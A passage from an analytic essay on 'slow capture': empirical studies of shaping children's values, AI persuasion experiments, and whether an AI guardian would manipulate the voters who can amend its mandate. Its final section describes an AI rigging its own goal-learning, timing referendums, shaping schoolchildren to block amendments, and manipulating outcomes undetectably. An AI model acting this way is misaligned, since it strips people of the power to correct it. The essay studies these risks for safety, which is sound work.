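The worked example assumed that a shaper could win 85% of each cohort. If nobody can influence real children nearly that much, slow capture is mostly a thought experiment. Governments have long tried to shape children's values, and over the past two decades economists and sociologists have measured what some of them achieved.

The difficulty of the task depends on the baseline, the share of each cohort that would have favoured lifting the ban anyway. If that share is 60%, a shaper who wants 85% has to win over 25 of the remaining 40 people in every 100, or about 63%. Economists call this the persuasion rate, the share of people without a given view who adopt it after exposure to a message. From a baseline of 70%, reaching 85% requires a persuasion rate of 50%. From a baseline of 60%, reaching the two thirds needed for an amendment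 requires a rate of only about 17%.

### What new textbooks did in China

Some of the best evidence on schooling comes from China, where the government introduced new high-school politics textbooks in one group of provinces after another between 2004 and 2010. This let researchers compare students in the same province who started high school a year apart, with the older students using only the old books and the younger ones using the new books. The government had also written down which attitudes it wanted the new books to produce.

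In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. They compared students taught from the new textbooks with students taught from the old ones, controlling for lasting differences between provinces and between year groups. The students with new textbooks trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and considered China more democratic. They were also more doubtful about unrestrained democracy and free markets, which was an aim of the new textbooks.

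Most of these shifts were between 10% and 20% of a standard deviation, which is small to moderate. The median persuasion rate was 8%, and the rate was above 20% on more than a quarter of the questions. Earlier estimates for Fox News were between 3% and 8%. The students' trust in banks, charities, foreign investors and other people was unchanged, so they had not become more trusting in general.

The reform failed to achieve several of its aims. The government wanted students to care more about the environment, but their attitudes moved slightly the other way, perhaps because they saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth. Their sense of national identity and their views of ethnic minorities barely changed. They were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, but they were not clearly more active in politics. The lack of a clear effect on political activity matters for slow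 capture, because a shaper needs to change votes as well as opinions. But many of these students had had little chance to vote, so the study provides little evidence about what they would do if they could.

Only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates completed the survey. The researchers later gave a paper version to 347 students who had ignored the original, and the effects were in the same direction on 8 of 12 measures. It is also hard to know how typical Peking University is. Its students are very good at learning textbooks, which could make the effect larger than elsewhere, but they have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which could make it smaller.

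I think the bigger reason to expect an underestimate is that both groups grew up with official textbooks. The study measures the effect of the Communist Party revising its message, and the gap between students who had the Party's schooling and students who didn't could be much larger.

The students also knew that the Party had political reasons for what it taught, and they could read other views online, but the books still persuaded some of them. This suggests that voters won't necessarily resist an influence just because they know about it.

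### Whether the effects last

Cantoni and colleagues surveyed their students one to four years after they had left school. Anyone trying to shape a generation's values for this purpose needs those values to last for decades, and the longest follow-up is of Germans who were children under the Nazis.

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used surveys of about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities from 1996 and 2006. They classed people as committed anti-Semites if they gave extreme answers to three questions, such as whether Jews were partly responsible for their own persecution. The share was 3.6% in other cohorts and 5.8 percentage points higher among people born in the 1930s. On a broader measure, the average of seven questions, the 1930s cohort scored 0.35 points higher on a seven-point scale, or roughly 0.3 of a standard deviation. The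 oldest people in that cohort were 15 when the regime fell, and by the time of the surveys they had lived for half a century in a country that officially condemned what they had been taught.

The gap shrinks to 3.9 percentage points for committed anti-Semites and 0.2 points on the broader scale when the comparison includes only Germans born before 1950. No group of German children escaped the regime, so the study can only compare those who grew up under it with people born earlier or later. Children of the 1930s also lived through bombing and defeat, which may have affected their views.

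The number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town did not predict how much more anti-Semitic its 1930s cohort was. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth organisations probably caused most of the extra anti-Semitism. They inferred this by elimination, because Nazi schooling was much the same everywhere and they could not compare towns with more and less of it.

East Germany is a longer-running case with a less extreme message. Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after accounting for their economic interests. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism for longest. The two economists calculated that the views of East and West would take one to two generations to converge.

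That forecast now looks too quick. In 1997 East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to say that the state should provide financial security for groups such as the sick and the old. When the survey repeated these questions in 2017, the gap on support for the sick was still almost 10 points, only 1.5 points smaller than in 2002. At that pace it would take about another century to close, although the gap on support for the unemployed was closing much faster. Individuals' views hardly converged between 2002 and 2017, and the gap narrowed mainly because younger people replaced older ones.

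East Germans had 45 years of communist schools, but they also had communist jobs, pensions and hospitals. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* quotes the economists as saying that communism's effect on preferences could come from indoctrination or simply from getting used to a large public sector. A guardian could also shape values in both ways, because people can adapt their preferences to a ban without any indoctrination.

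### Parents and backlash

The Nazi message worked better in areas where anti-Semitic parties had won votes in the past. Voigtländer and Voth looked up how each area had voted between 1890 and 1912, when several small parties campaigned on little except hostility to Jews. Where those parties had won no votes, the share of committed anti-Semites was about 4 percentage points higher in the 1930s cohort than in other cohorts. Every ten percentage points of past support for the parties added about another 4 points to that gap. The researchers suggest that confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's existing beliefs, explains the pattern. Children in areas with more past support were also more likely to hear the same thing at home and at school.

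The effects also seem to have outlived the pupils' generation. In towns where indoctrination had worked best, even people born after 1975 were more anti-Semitic than their towns' older voting records would suggest. Germans born to East German parents after reunification also tend to share their parents' views on the state, wherever they now live.

A shaper therefore does better by strengthening beliefs parents already hold than by introducing new ones. In the worked example, 65% of adults support the ban at the start, which gives a guardian that wants to keep it an advantage over a faction that wants to lift it.

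After the First World War, several US states barred German from their schools, hoping to turn the children of immigrants into Americans. Fouka (2016), in *Backlash*, found that the affected children were later less likely to volunteer in the Second World War, and more likely to marry other German Americans and give their own children distinctly German names. The study compared people in neighbouring counties across a state border, where only one state had a ban. At least one of these effects was small, at about 1 percentage point, according to a summary by SIOE, a society for economists who study institutions.

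This probably happened because parents compensated at home for what the schools had stopped teaching. In a later talk, Fouka (2023) supported this explanation with figures on Sunday-school attendance and church services held in German. Fouka also listed language policies that worked, in nineteenth-century France and twentieth-century Catalonia, and others that had no effect, so backlash does not always follow.

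China's textbooks did not provoke a backlash, perhaps partly because the reform replaced one official book with another, while the American laws took away something families could see and cared about. German Americans also had churches where they could teach their children something else. Backlash seems to require parents who notice the shaping, object to it and have another place to teach. Someone trying to shape values without provoking a backlash would therefore avoid bans and change the lessons gradually. An AI guardian could go further and close the other places where parents teach, such as Sunday schools.

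A little backlash could cancel a typical effect. If 60% of people already support the amendment, a persuasion rate of 8% adds 3.2 percentage points to support. That gain would disappear if one in 19 existing supporters turned against the amendment in annoyance.

### How settled adults are

Slow capture targets children because adults are thought to be harder to change. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested this with American survey data from 2006 to 2014, in which the same people were interviewed three times at two-year intervals. They wanted to separate lasting changes of mind from passing moods and careless answers. If someone's view is settled and an odd answer is noise, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. If people really change their minds, the second answer should predict the third better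 than the first does.

One question was whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If those changes were only noise, about 129 of the 257 would have given the new answer again in the third interview, and 147 did. So about 18 people, fewer than 1% of the sample, showed signs of lasting change.

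Most of the 183 questions and scales followed this pattern, and about 40% showed no lasting change at all. Views on gender, race and civil liberties were often settled by 18, the youngest age in the survey. On some other questions, including whether people called themselves liberal or conservative, lasting change disappeared after 30. If adults rarely change their views, public opinion has to move mainly as younger cohorts replace older ones. Kiley and Vaisey think this is how American opinion on legalising marijuana shifted in recent years.

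Other researchers give more weight to change in adulthood. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used longer surveys from five countries and found lasting change on most of 428 measures. But the average person moved by only about 0.07 of a standard deviation in ten years, according to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues. Their own analysis of 609 questions attributes less than 10% of the lasting differences between adults to change during the surveys. The two sides mainly disagree about how to describe these results.

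The worked example's assumption that adults never change their minds is therefore close to correct. If 1 in 200 supporters changed their minds each year and no opponents did, roughly the pace in the abortion example, the shaper who wins 85% of each cohort would need about 49 years instead of 38.

Kiley and Vaisey's findings call for caution for two reasons. Their method ignores any shift that moves everyone in the same direction by the same amount, which is the kind of shift a shaper with control of the media might produce. Gay rights were also a clear exception to the general pattern. All six questions on the subject showed lasting change among adults, probably because the issue was so prominent. A campaign to amend a guardian's mandate would be prominent too, so more adults might reconsider the ban than these averages would predict.

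Television can also change what adults do, but it is often hard to tell whether it is changing behavior or reflecting it, as the Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) points out. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) addressed this problem by using differences in when areas of Brazil began receiving Globo, the network that made nearly all of the country's soap operas. Its soap operas showed families much smaller than real ones. In census data from 1970 to 1991, women in areas with Globo's signal had significantly fewer children. The effect was strongest among poorer women and in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that women were deciding to stop having children earlier. The names parents chose for their children also suggested that the soap operas, and not just television in general, had an influence.

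These women were adults, and they changed one of the most important decisions of their lives without anyone arguing with them. But a census records births, not values. Some of the women may always have wanted fewer children and learned from television that other people lived that way. The result is therefore weak evidence that a soap opera about the banned technology could win a referendum.

### The measured effects in the worked example

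None of these studies measured opinions on a guardian's ban, so applying their results to one gives only a rough idea of scale. The table's estimates for the Chinese textbooks use persuasion rates. Those for the two German cases come from shifting an assumed bell curve of opinions on the ban by the measured amount, about 0.3 standard deviations for the Nazi cohort and 0.4 for East Germans in 1997. Each entry gives the resulting support in every new cohort and the time until the amendment passes.

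| Effect on each cohort | Baseline of 60% | Baseline of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| No shaper | 60%, never | 70%, 54 years |
| Chinese textbooks, median persuasion rate (8%) | 63%, never | 72%, 51 years |
| Chinese textbooks, a stronger result (20%) | 68%, 58 years | 76%, 46 years |
| Childhood under the Nazis | 71%, 53 years | 80%, 43 years |
| Life in East Germany | 74%, 48 years | 82%, 40 years |
| Shaper in the worked example | 85%, 38 years | 85%, 38 years |

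No measured effect would raise support to 85%, even from a baseline of 70% and with a dictatorship running the schools. From a baseline of 60%, the typical textbook effect would not be enough to pass the amendment. The stronger effects would pass it, but only narrowly. With the smaller estimate of the Nazi effect, which comes from comparing against other Germans born before 1950, support would stop just short of two thirds.

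Preventing an amendment is much easier. A guardian can hold support in each cohort to 66% instead of 70% with a persuasion rate of less than 6%, which is below the median for the Chinese textbooks. At the median rate of 8%, it could block the amendment permanently whenever baseline support was below about 72%. Ordinary schooling may therefore be strong enough for a guardian to prevent change, though it is probably too weak for an ambitious faction.

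A shaper could also combine several influences. If each had a persuasion rate of 8% and worked independently, three would raise support from 60% to about 69%, and twelve would raise it to 85%. In practice their effects would probably overlap, because someone who resists the textbook may resist the television series for the same reasons.

The shaper could gain more by persisting across generations. Suppose children would otherwise come of age with their parents' level of support, as the German evidence partly suggests, and the shaper adds a persuasion rate of 8% in each generation. If a generation lasts 30 years, support among new voters rises from 63% to 66% and then to 69%, and the amendment passes after about 81 years.

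Large shifts in values do happen. In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and three decades later so few did that researchers dropped the question from their survey. But that change had many causes, including a social movement and the arguments it won. Nobody has shown that a single party can produce a shift of that size on demand.

### Evidence that would settle the question

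The most useful study would follow ordinary children, not only elite students, from school into middle age. Some would learn from a curriculum that favours one side of a disputed public question, and others from one that presents both sides. Researchers would need to record how they voted as well as their stated views, and whether their parents opposed the lessons. A government could make this possible by introducing a curriculum at different times in different places, as China did. Another Chinese reform began to unify the country's history textbooks in 2017 (Xu, 2025), and its first pupils are now reaching adulthood.

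Researchers could already run a cheaper test by repeating Cantoni and colleagues' 2013 survey with the same students, who are now in their early to middle thirties, past the age at which many political views seem to settle. If those who used the new textbooks still trust officials more than those who used the old ones, a single change of textbook can probably affect how people vote for the rest of their lives. If the difference has disappeared, a shaper would have to keep influencing people long after they left school, and slow capture by ordinary means would be much harder than the worked example suggests.

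## What AI adds to the power to shape values

A textbook gives every pupil the same argument, but an AI system can answer each pupil's objections, talking with all of them at once for as long as they continue. Several research teams have measured how much such conversations change people's views, mostly by testing opinions on political issues. Only a few have tested values, the broad goals, such as security or personal success, that guide people's choices across many situations. Someone who learns something about jobs can change her opinion of the minimum wage and still care about poverty as much as before. Slow capture changes people's values, so the experiments on opinions measure only a closely related effect.

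### How far one conversation moves an opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), ran the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults and 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model told to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. Compared with a control group, participants moved about 9 points towards the model's side.

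Conversation moved people more than a written message did. People who read 200 words by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, moved 6.9 points, and people who talked to it moved 3.6 points further. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained among people who had talked to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model.

The researchers also measured what makes a model more persuasive.

| Difference between models or conditions | Gain in points |
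|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Instructions to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
| OpenAI's retraining of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

For a shaper, the model that picks replies is probably the most useful of these. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, and at every turn it chose the one it rated most persuasive from at least 12. With its help, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a faction wouldn't need the cooperation of a large AI company. The faction would also learn what works faster than a government that changes its textbooks and waits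 years for the results. A million pupils who each talked to an AI tutor once would produce more conversations in one day than this experiment used, though the shaper would still need some way to measure what the pupils thought.

Information about the listener helped surprisingly little, and presenting facts persuaded people more than psychological tactics did. Models told to recast an issue in terms of the listener's moral values were less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. This suggests that the conversations mostly changed people's beliefs about the world rather than their values.

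More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Across all models, 81% of claims passed the fact-check, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% otherwise. The researchers estimated that a model that combined every advantage would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points if they started out disagreeing, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. David Rand, a senior author, explains in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model that runs out of good evidence "has to start grasping at straws".

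A model instructed to make things up was no more persuasive, so falsehood itself didn't seem to help. Someone patiently trying to shape values could therefore use only true facts, selecting which ones to mention, and fact-checkers would find nothing to correct.

Hause Lin and colleagues published a companion study of voters in *Nature* on the same day. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that increase remained after a month (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support rose even though participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

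The largest shifts came in Massachusetts, where about 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs and their views shifted by 10 points or more. Of these experiments, this one most resembles a vote on an amendment that lifts a ban. Most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years earlier, but probably few had thought much about psychedelics. Views on an unfamiliar technology might be just as easy to shift before a vote, at least until a campaign made the technology widely known.

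### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares chatbots with ordinary political advertising. It reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models, all available by late 2025. In the first, some participants watched a short video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges, and others discussed the question with a chatbot. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3.

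The researchers had planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so they used an estimate from an earlier study. The chatbots were more persuasive in that comparison too. They also had more time to make their case, since they typically wrote more than 600 words and the videos lasted a minute at most.

Instructing models to use information made no difference to persuasion overall, so one of the main results from Hackenburg and colleagues did not replicate here. The instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from about 20 points to 11. The best way to persuade people therefore seems to vary by model, and a shaper would have to keep testing.

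The video result is a good reason to be cautious about the chatbot result. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on real votes at less than one percentage point, yet a single video in this survey shifted opinion by 13.5 points. Choosing a candidate is different from judging a policy, but much of the gap probably comes from the survey itself, in which people pay attention to one side, hear no reply and answer straight away. If the chatbots' effect shrinks by the same proportion outside the survey, a conversation 50% more persuasive than the video would shift a real vote by about 1.5 points at most.

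The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) mentions that people may also avoid long political conversations when nobody is paying them. This limit on AI's influence is much weaker in a school, where pupils have to use the tutor they are given.

Changing people's opinions also doesn't guarantee that they will vote accordingly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that models persuaded people to sign real British petitions while hiding that this was their aim. But signing a petition takes a moment, and someone shaping future generations' values needs people to vote as intended decades later.

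### Warnings that did not help

A biased writing assistant is harder to notice than a chatbot that takes a side in an argument. For *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write about disputed subjects, many of them with an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both of their experiments.

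In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some had an assistant that favoured the tests and could accept its suggestions by pressing a key. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than those of people who wrote unaided. Even the people who accepted none of the suggestions, about 30%, shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

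In the second, the researchers recorded the views of 1,097 people weeks in advance, on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. They warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others straight afterwards. Neither made any difference to the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". Most people who saw the suggestions thought they were balanced and denied being influenced by them.

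Telling people afterwards is a small version of the disclosure test. The faction in the worked example can't lose many converts that way in year 40 and still succeed, and this experiment suggests it might keep nearly all of them. The disclosure was weak, though, because people learned only that the assistant was biased and had little time to think about it. The researchers also didn't check whether the shift lasted.

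### Moral judgments

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested something closer to values. They recruited 53 people through the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, and gave each of them eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. Participants rated how immoral each one was, from 1 to 9. They spent five minutes discussing four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating. After reading the other four, they chatted with a different bot about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each scenario again after the chat, and 47 of them rated the scenarios a third time about two weeks later.

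The chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. High ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and 6.8 two weeks later. Only 26 people had low ratings, which rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Average ratings of the scenarios people hadn't discussed barely changed.

This design has a serious weakness. People who give an unusually high or low rating one day tend to give a more ordinary one later, because part of any extreme answer is chance. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, so this effect, called regression to the mean, would look like successful persuasion. The average for the undiscussed scenarios can't rule it out, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel each other.

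Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating the high and low ratings among the undiscussed scenarios. Neither group had changed significantly right after the chat, so the chatbot's immediate effect looks real. But two weeks later the high ratings of undiscussed scenarios had fallen too, while those of discussed scenarios had stayed about the same since the chat. The researchers took this as proof that the persuasion lasted. But the difference between the two was shrinking, so their claim that the effect grew over the two weeks looks doubtful. A better experiment would have the chatbot push half of the high ratings up instead of down.

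The evidence that participants didn't notice the influence is even weaker. The researchers never asked whether anyone had noticed. They concluded that people were unaware because they found no significant difference in how likable and convincing participants rated each chatbot. But people can notice that a chatbot is trying to influence them and still find it likable and convincing.

Judgments about these scenarios were also easier to change, because the researchers had chosen ones that people in a pilot study found moderately immoral and didn't feel very sure about. Someone can judge the manager less harshly after thinking about his situation and still value fairness as much as before. Participants also rated how severely each person deserved to be punished, and the chatbot's overall effect on those ratings had disappeared two weeks later.

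### Value priorities

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values more directly in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, using a standard questionnaire on how much people care about things like success, tradition and helping others. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Before advising on one of the dilemmas, most participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the rest read a fixed text based on the same models' answers. The models had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any value.

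Even so, people who had talked to a model gave more weight to their own interests, relative to their obligations to others, than people who had read the text. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, larger than most of the textbook effects in China. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

This doesn't contradict the Hong Kong result, because Teng and colleagues' chatbot was trying to change people's minds and these models weren't. The participants in Hong Kong also rated the same scenarios again and may have remembered what they had concluded, whereas the Americans moved on to a new problem. A shaper needs values that carry over to new problems, because the amendment may not exist yet when the voters are at school. Rahman and colleagues found hardly any carry-over, and Teng and colleagues didn't test for it. Deliberate attempts may do better,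 since Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise whose effects on people's values were still detectable four weeks later.

In their experiment, models from three competing companies also moved people in nearly the same direction. Schools that buy their AI tutors from different suppliers may therefore be less independent than they look, which is a problem for anyone who wants to divide control over upbringing.

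### People who ask an AI what is right

Outside experiments, some people hand their moral judgments to an AI without any encouragement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations showed a severe form, in which the user relies on the assistant systematically and might write something like "I only trust your ethical guidance". At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases.

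These figures measure how many people ask for moral judgments, not how many adopt them. The researchers found signs that some users had come to believe false things, or had sent messages written by the AI and regretted it. They detected no case of someone adopting a value judgment that wasn't their own. But their method relied on signs such as a user expressing regret in the conversation, and someone whose values had really changed would have no reason to express regret.

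Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which the researchers saw a moderate or severe risk of this kind. A company that trains its assistant to please people could therefore encourage them to hand over their judgment, even if the company doesn't want to influence anyone.

The study would be a poor guide to children because it treats a judgment as distorted when it departs from the person's own values. A child who has always asked an assistant what is right may have no values apart from the ones its answers taught. In that case, even if someone used the assistant to shape the child's values and succeeded completely, the result would not count as distortion.

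### From one conversation to a whole childhood

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues had chatbots argue only with people who disagreed with the chatbot's position. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most persuasive, won over about 19 in every 100. If 40% of that effect lasts a month, roughly as Hackenburg and colleagues found, between 7 and 8 in every 100 would still be persuaded by then. This is close to the 8% median for China's new textbooks, although the textbook effect lasted at least a year after the students left school.

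The total change over a childhood depends almost entirely on whether such effects add up. Suppose 60% of a cohort would support lifting the ban anyway, and 7.5% of the remaining opponents permanently switch sides in each of 12 school years. The cohort would reach voting age with 84% support, almost exactly the figure used in the worked example, and the amendment would pass after about 39 years.

If the effects instead keep fading at the same monthly rate, a tutor that argued with pupils once a month would hold support between about 64% and 71% while they were at school, but support would fall back to about 60% within a few months of their leaving. To prevent that, the shaper would have to keep talking to people for the rest of their lives. An AI assistant that people use every day could do this, though schools can't. Even then the shaper would need new cohorts, because the same monthly conversations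 would raise support among the original electorate from 35% to only about 53%.

Blocking an amendment takes much less persuasion. When the chatbots argued against a policy, the most effective one led about 12 in every 100 of the policy's supporters to stop supporting it. If 40% of that effect lasted, support in a cohort would fall from 70% to 66.7%, right at the two-thirds line. A guardian trying to keep its ban might need little more than one effective conversation with each voter, provided the remaining effect didn't fade further.

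These calculations use results from adults who answered a survey within minutes. Children could be easier to influence because they have fewer settled opinions to defend, or harder because they may learn to ignore a tutor that keeps bringing up politics.

### AI tutors in schools

In December 2025, El Salvador's government and xAI announced that xAI's model Grok would tutor more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools. On the planned two-year timetable, the rollout would now be about halfway. Its stated purpose is personalised teaching, not politics, and Grok 4 was the least persuasive model in Chen and colleagues' second experiment. But the agreement gives one company's model a role in educating a large share of a country's children, and the company can change the model at any time.

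An ordinary update can change how persuasive and accurate a model is. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, one version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than a version seven months older, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. China took six years to introduce its new politics textbooks across the provinces, and any parent could read one. An AI company can update every pupil's tutor overnight, and because each pupil has a different conversation, parents have no single text to object to. A backlash like the one that followed America's bans on German lessons would therefore be much less likely.

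Other places moved to restrict AI in schools in 2026. New York City announced a ban on pupils using generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles a moratorium for all pupils, as Education Week reported in September. Britain also announced restrictions. Such rules keep a shaper from using AI to reach pupils in the classroom, where attendance is compulsory, but they can do little about what children ask a chatbot at home.

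No experiment has followed children through years of conversations with an AI. The longest follow-up in the chatbot experiments was about a month, and the participants were adults who had formed most of their values without AI. El Salvador could provide the first real evidence. If Grok reaches some schools a year or more before others, researchers could compare pupils in the two groups, much as Cantoni and colleagues did in China. They would have to survey the later schools before Grok arrives there, which on the original timetable gives them about a year.

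## Whether a guardian can be built not to shape its amenders

Persuasion experiments show how much an AI system could change people's opinions. Whether a guardian would use that ability depends largely on its goals, which its founders choose. A guardian that cares only about its present mandate has a reason to prevent amendments, so the founders might instead give it a goal such as carrying out whatever mandate the amenders want. It would then have no reason to prevent amendments. But some mandates are easier to carry out than others, and the guardian could improve its results by raising people who want an easy one.

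### Amenders who are easy to satisfy

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem on a small scale. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than urging her to eat vegetables. So it calms her down and orders fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

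A guardian's job is hard when its mandate strictly limits surveillance, but becomes easy if voters stop minding surveillance. If the guardian's goal is to satisfy voters, it gets the same credit for changing their wishes as for meeting them.

Disagreement among voters makes this worse, since any mandate will leave some of them unhappy. Carroll and colleagues point out that under some methods for combining a group's preferences over time, the best plan can begin with actions that everybody dislikes, if those actions later bring everyone into agreement. A guardian using such a method could choose forty years of unpopular schooling if it expected centuries of unanimous votes afterwards.

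### A child who chooses which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies AI systems that learn their goal while already acting on it. Its main example is a child who can't decide between banking and medicine and asks one parent, whose answer settles the matter. Banking is easier to do well in: the child would score 10 points as a banker who wants to be a banker, but only 1 as a doctor who wants to be a doctor.

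Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child can then choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. If it prefers banking, it asks the mother. This way of learning is riggable, meaning the learner can push the goal it expects to end up with in a direction it prefers.

Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The process is unriggable, because nothing the child does changes the average of the goals it might end up with. If the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the child's career, but the child can't know in advance which career that will be.

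Finally, suppose the parents always agree but the child doesn't know what they think. Asking either parent tells the child what both already think. This kind of learning is uninfluenceable, because facts about the world determine the goal and the learner can only discover them.

A guardian must learn which mandate the amenders want, and it learns this through a vote instead of by asking a parent. The process is riggable if the guardian can decide whom to ask or when. In the worked example, where a shaper wins 85% of each cohort, a vote on lifting the ban fails in year 37 and passes in year 38, so a guardian can choose the result by choosing the date. A guardian that runs the schools has even more control, because it can shape the values of the people who will vote. The founders could make the process uninfluenceable only if the amenders' wishes were a settled fact before the guardian affected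 them, and there is no such fact about people who haven't been born.

Armstrong and colleagues showed that riggable learners behave oddly. They simulated the child on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each move lost the child 0.1 points. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the child walked over to hear her say it and then back to the money, scoring 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9, but only an actual answer could change the child's goal.

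When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent asked neither. Its goal therefore remained an even mixture of banking and medicine, so it went straight for the money and credited itself with 4.9 points. By the standard either parent would have given it, it scored −0.1. A guardian that learned this way would hold pointless referendums it was sure to win and put off those it expected to lose, so it should not control when referendums are held.

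It might also waste resources by everyone's standards. In another version of the example, the child loses one point by asking the mother, whichever career follows. The child asks her anyway, because 9 points as a banker is still better than 1 as a doctor. A guardian might similarly pay for decades of lessons in favour of home searches, even if supporters and opponents of searches would both call the lessons a waste of money.

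A guardian could still manipulate an unriggable amendment process. Suppose an AI is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its colour. It normally wants its own side to win, but before the toss it can arrange to want the other side to win instead. The process is unriggable because the chance that the AI ends up wanting White to win is one half either way. It would still make the arrangement, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, a guardian could make convenient amendments pass and inconvenient ones fail without changing the number that pass, so an auditor who only counted amendments would not notice.

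### The vote that would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy and illustrate it with an envelope. If someone tells an AI to pursue whatever goal is in the envelope an hour from now, the AI can write the goal itself. If the instruction is instead to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the AI on, it gains nothing by writing one, because its own message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

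Founders could instruct a guardian to obey the vote that people would have cast if it had not shaped them. Suppose 70% of voters would have wanted the ban lifted, but the guardian's schools have reduced this to 66%. The guardian would still have to lift the ban, so it would have had no reason to use its schools to influence the vote.

The remedy worked in the simulations. The correct career was the one the mother would name if the child walked straight to her. When the parents' answers were independent, an ordinary learner asked the father because he was closer, and averaged 2.45 points by the mother's standard. A learner with the counterfactual goal went to the mother and averaged 5.0. But that learner could find out what she would say by walking over to her, and nobody can ask the voters of a world in which the guardian was never switched on.

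Someone would have to estimate their votes instead, and after 40 years the estimate would rest on guesses about everything else that would have gone differently. If the guardian made the estimate, nobody could check it against a result. If a panel of historians made it, the guardian might have a reason to influence them, and the process would be riggable again.

The imaginary voters also know too little about life under the guardian. Suppose the guardian enforces its ban by reading everyone's messages, and people come to hate it. The amendment channel exists partly so that they can act on this kind of experience. Voters in a world without a guardian would have no such complaint, so a rule that removed all of the guardian's influence would also remove the protest. The founders could instead ask what people would have wanted if the guardian had enforced its mandate and stayed out of the schools.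 That is a better question, but if the guardian did enter the schools, nobody can observe the answer either.

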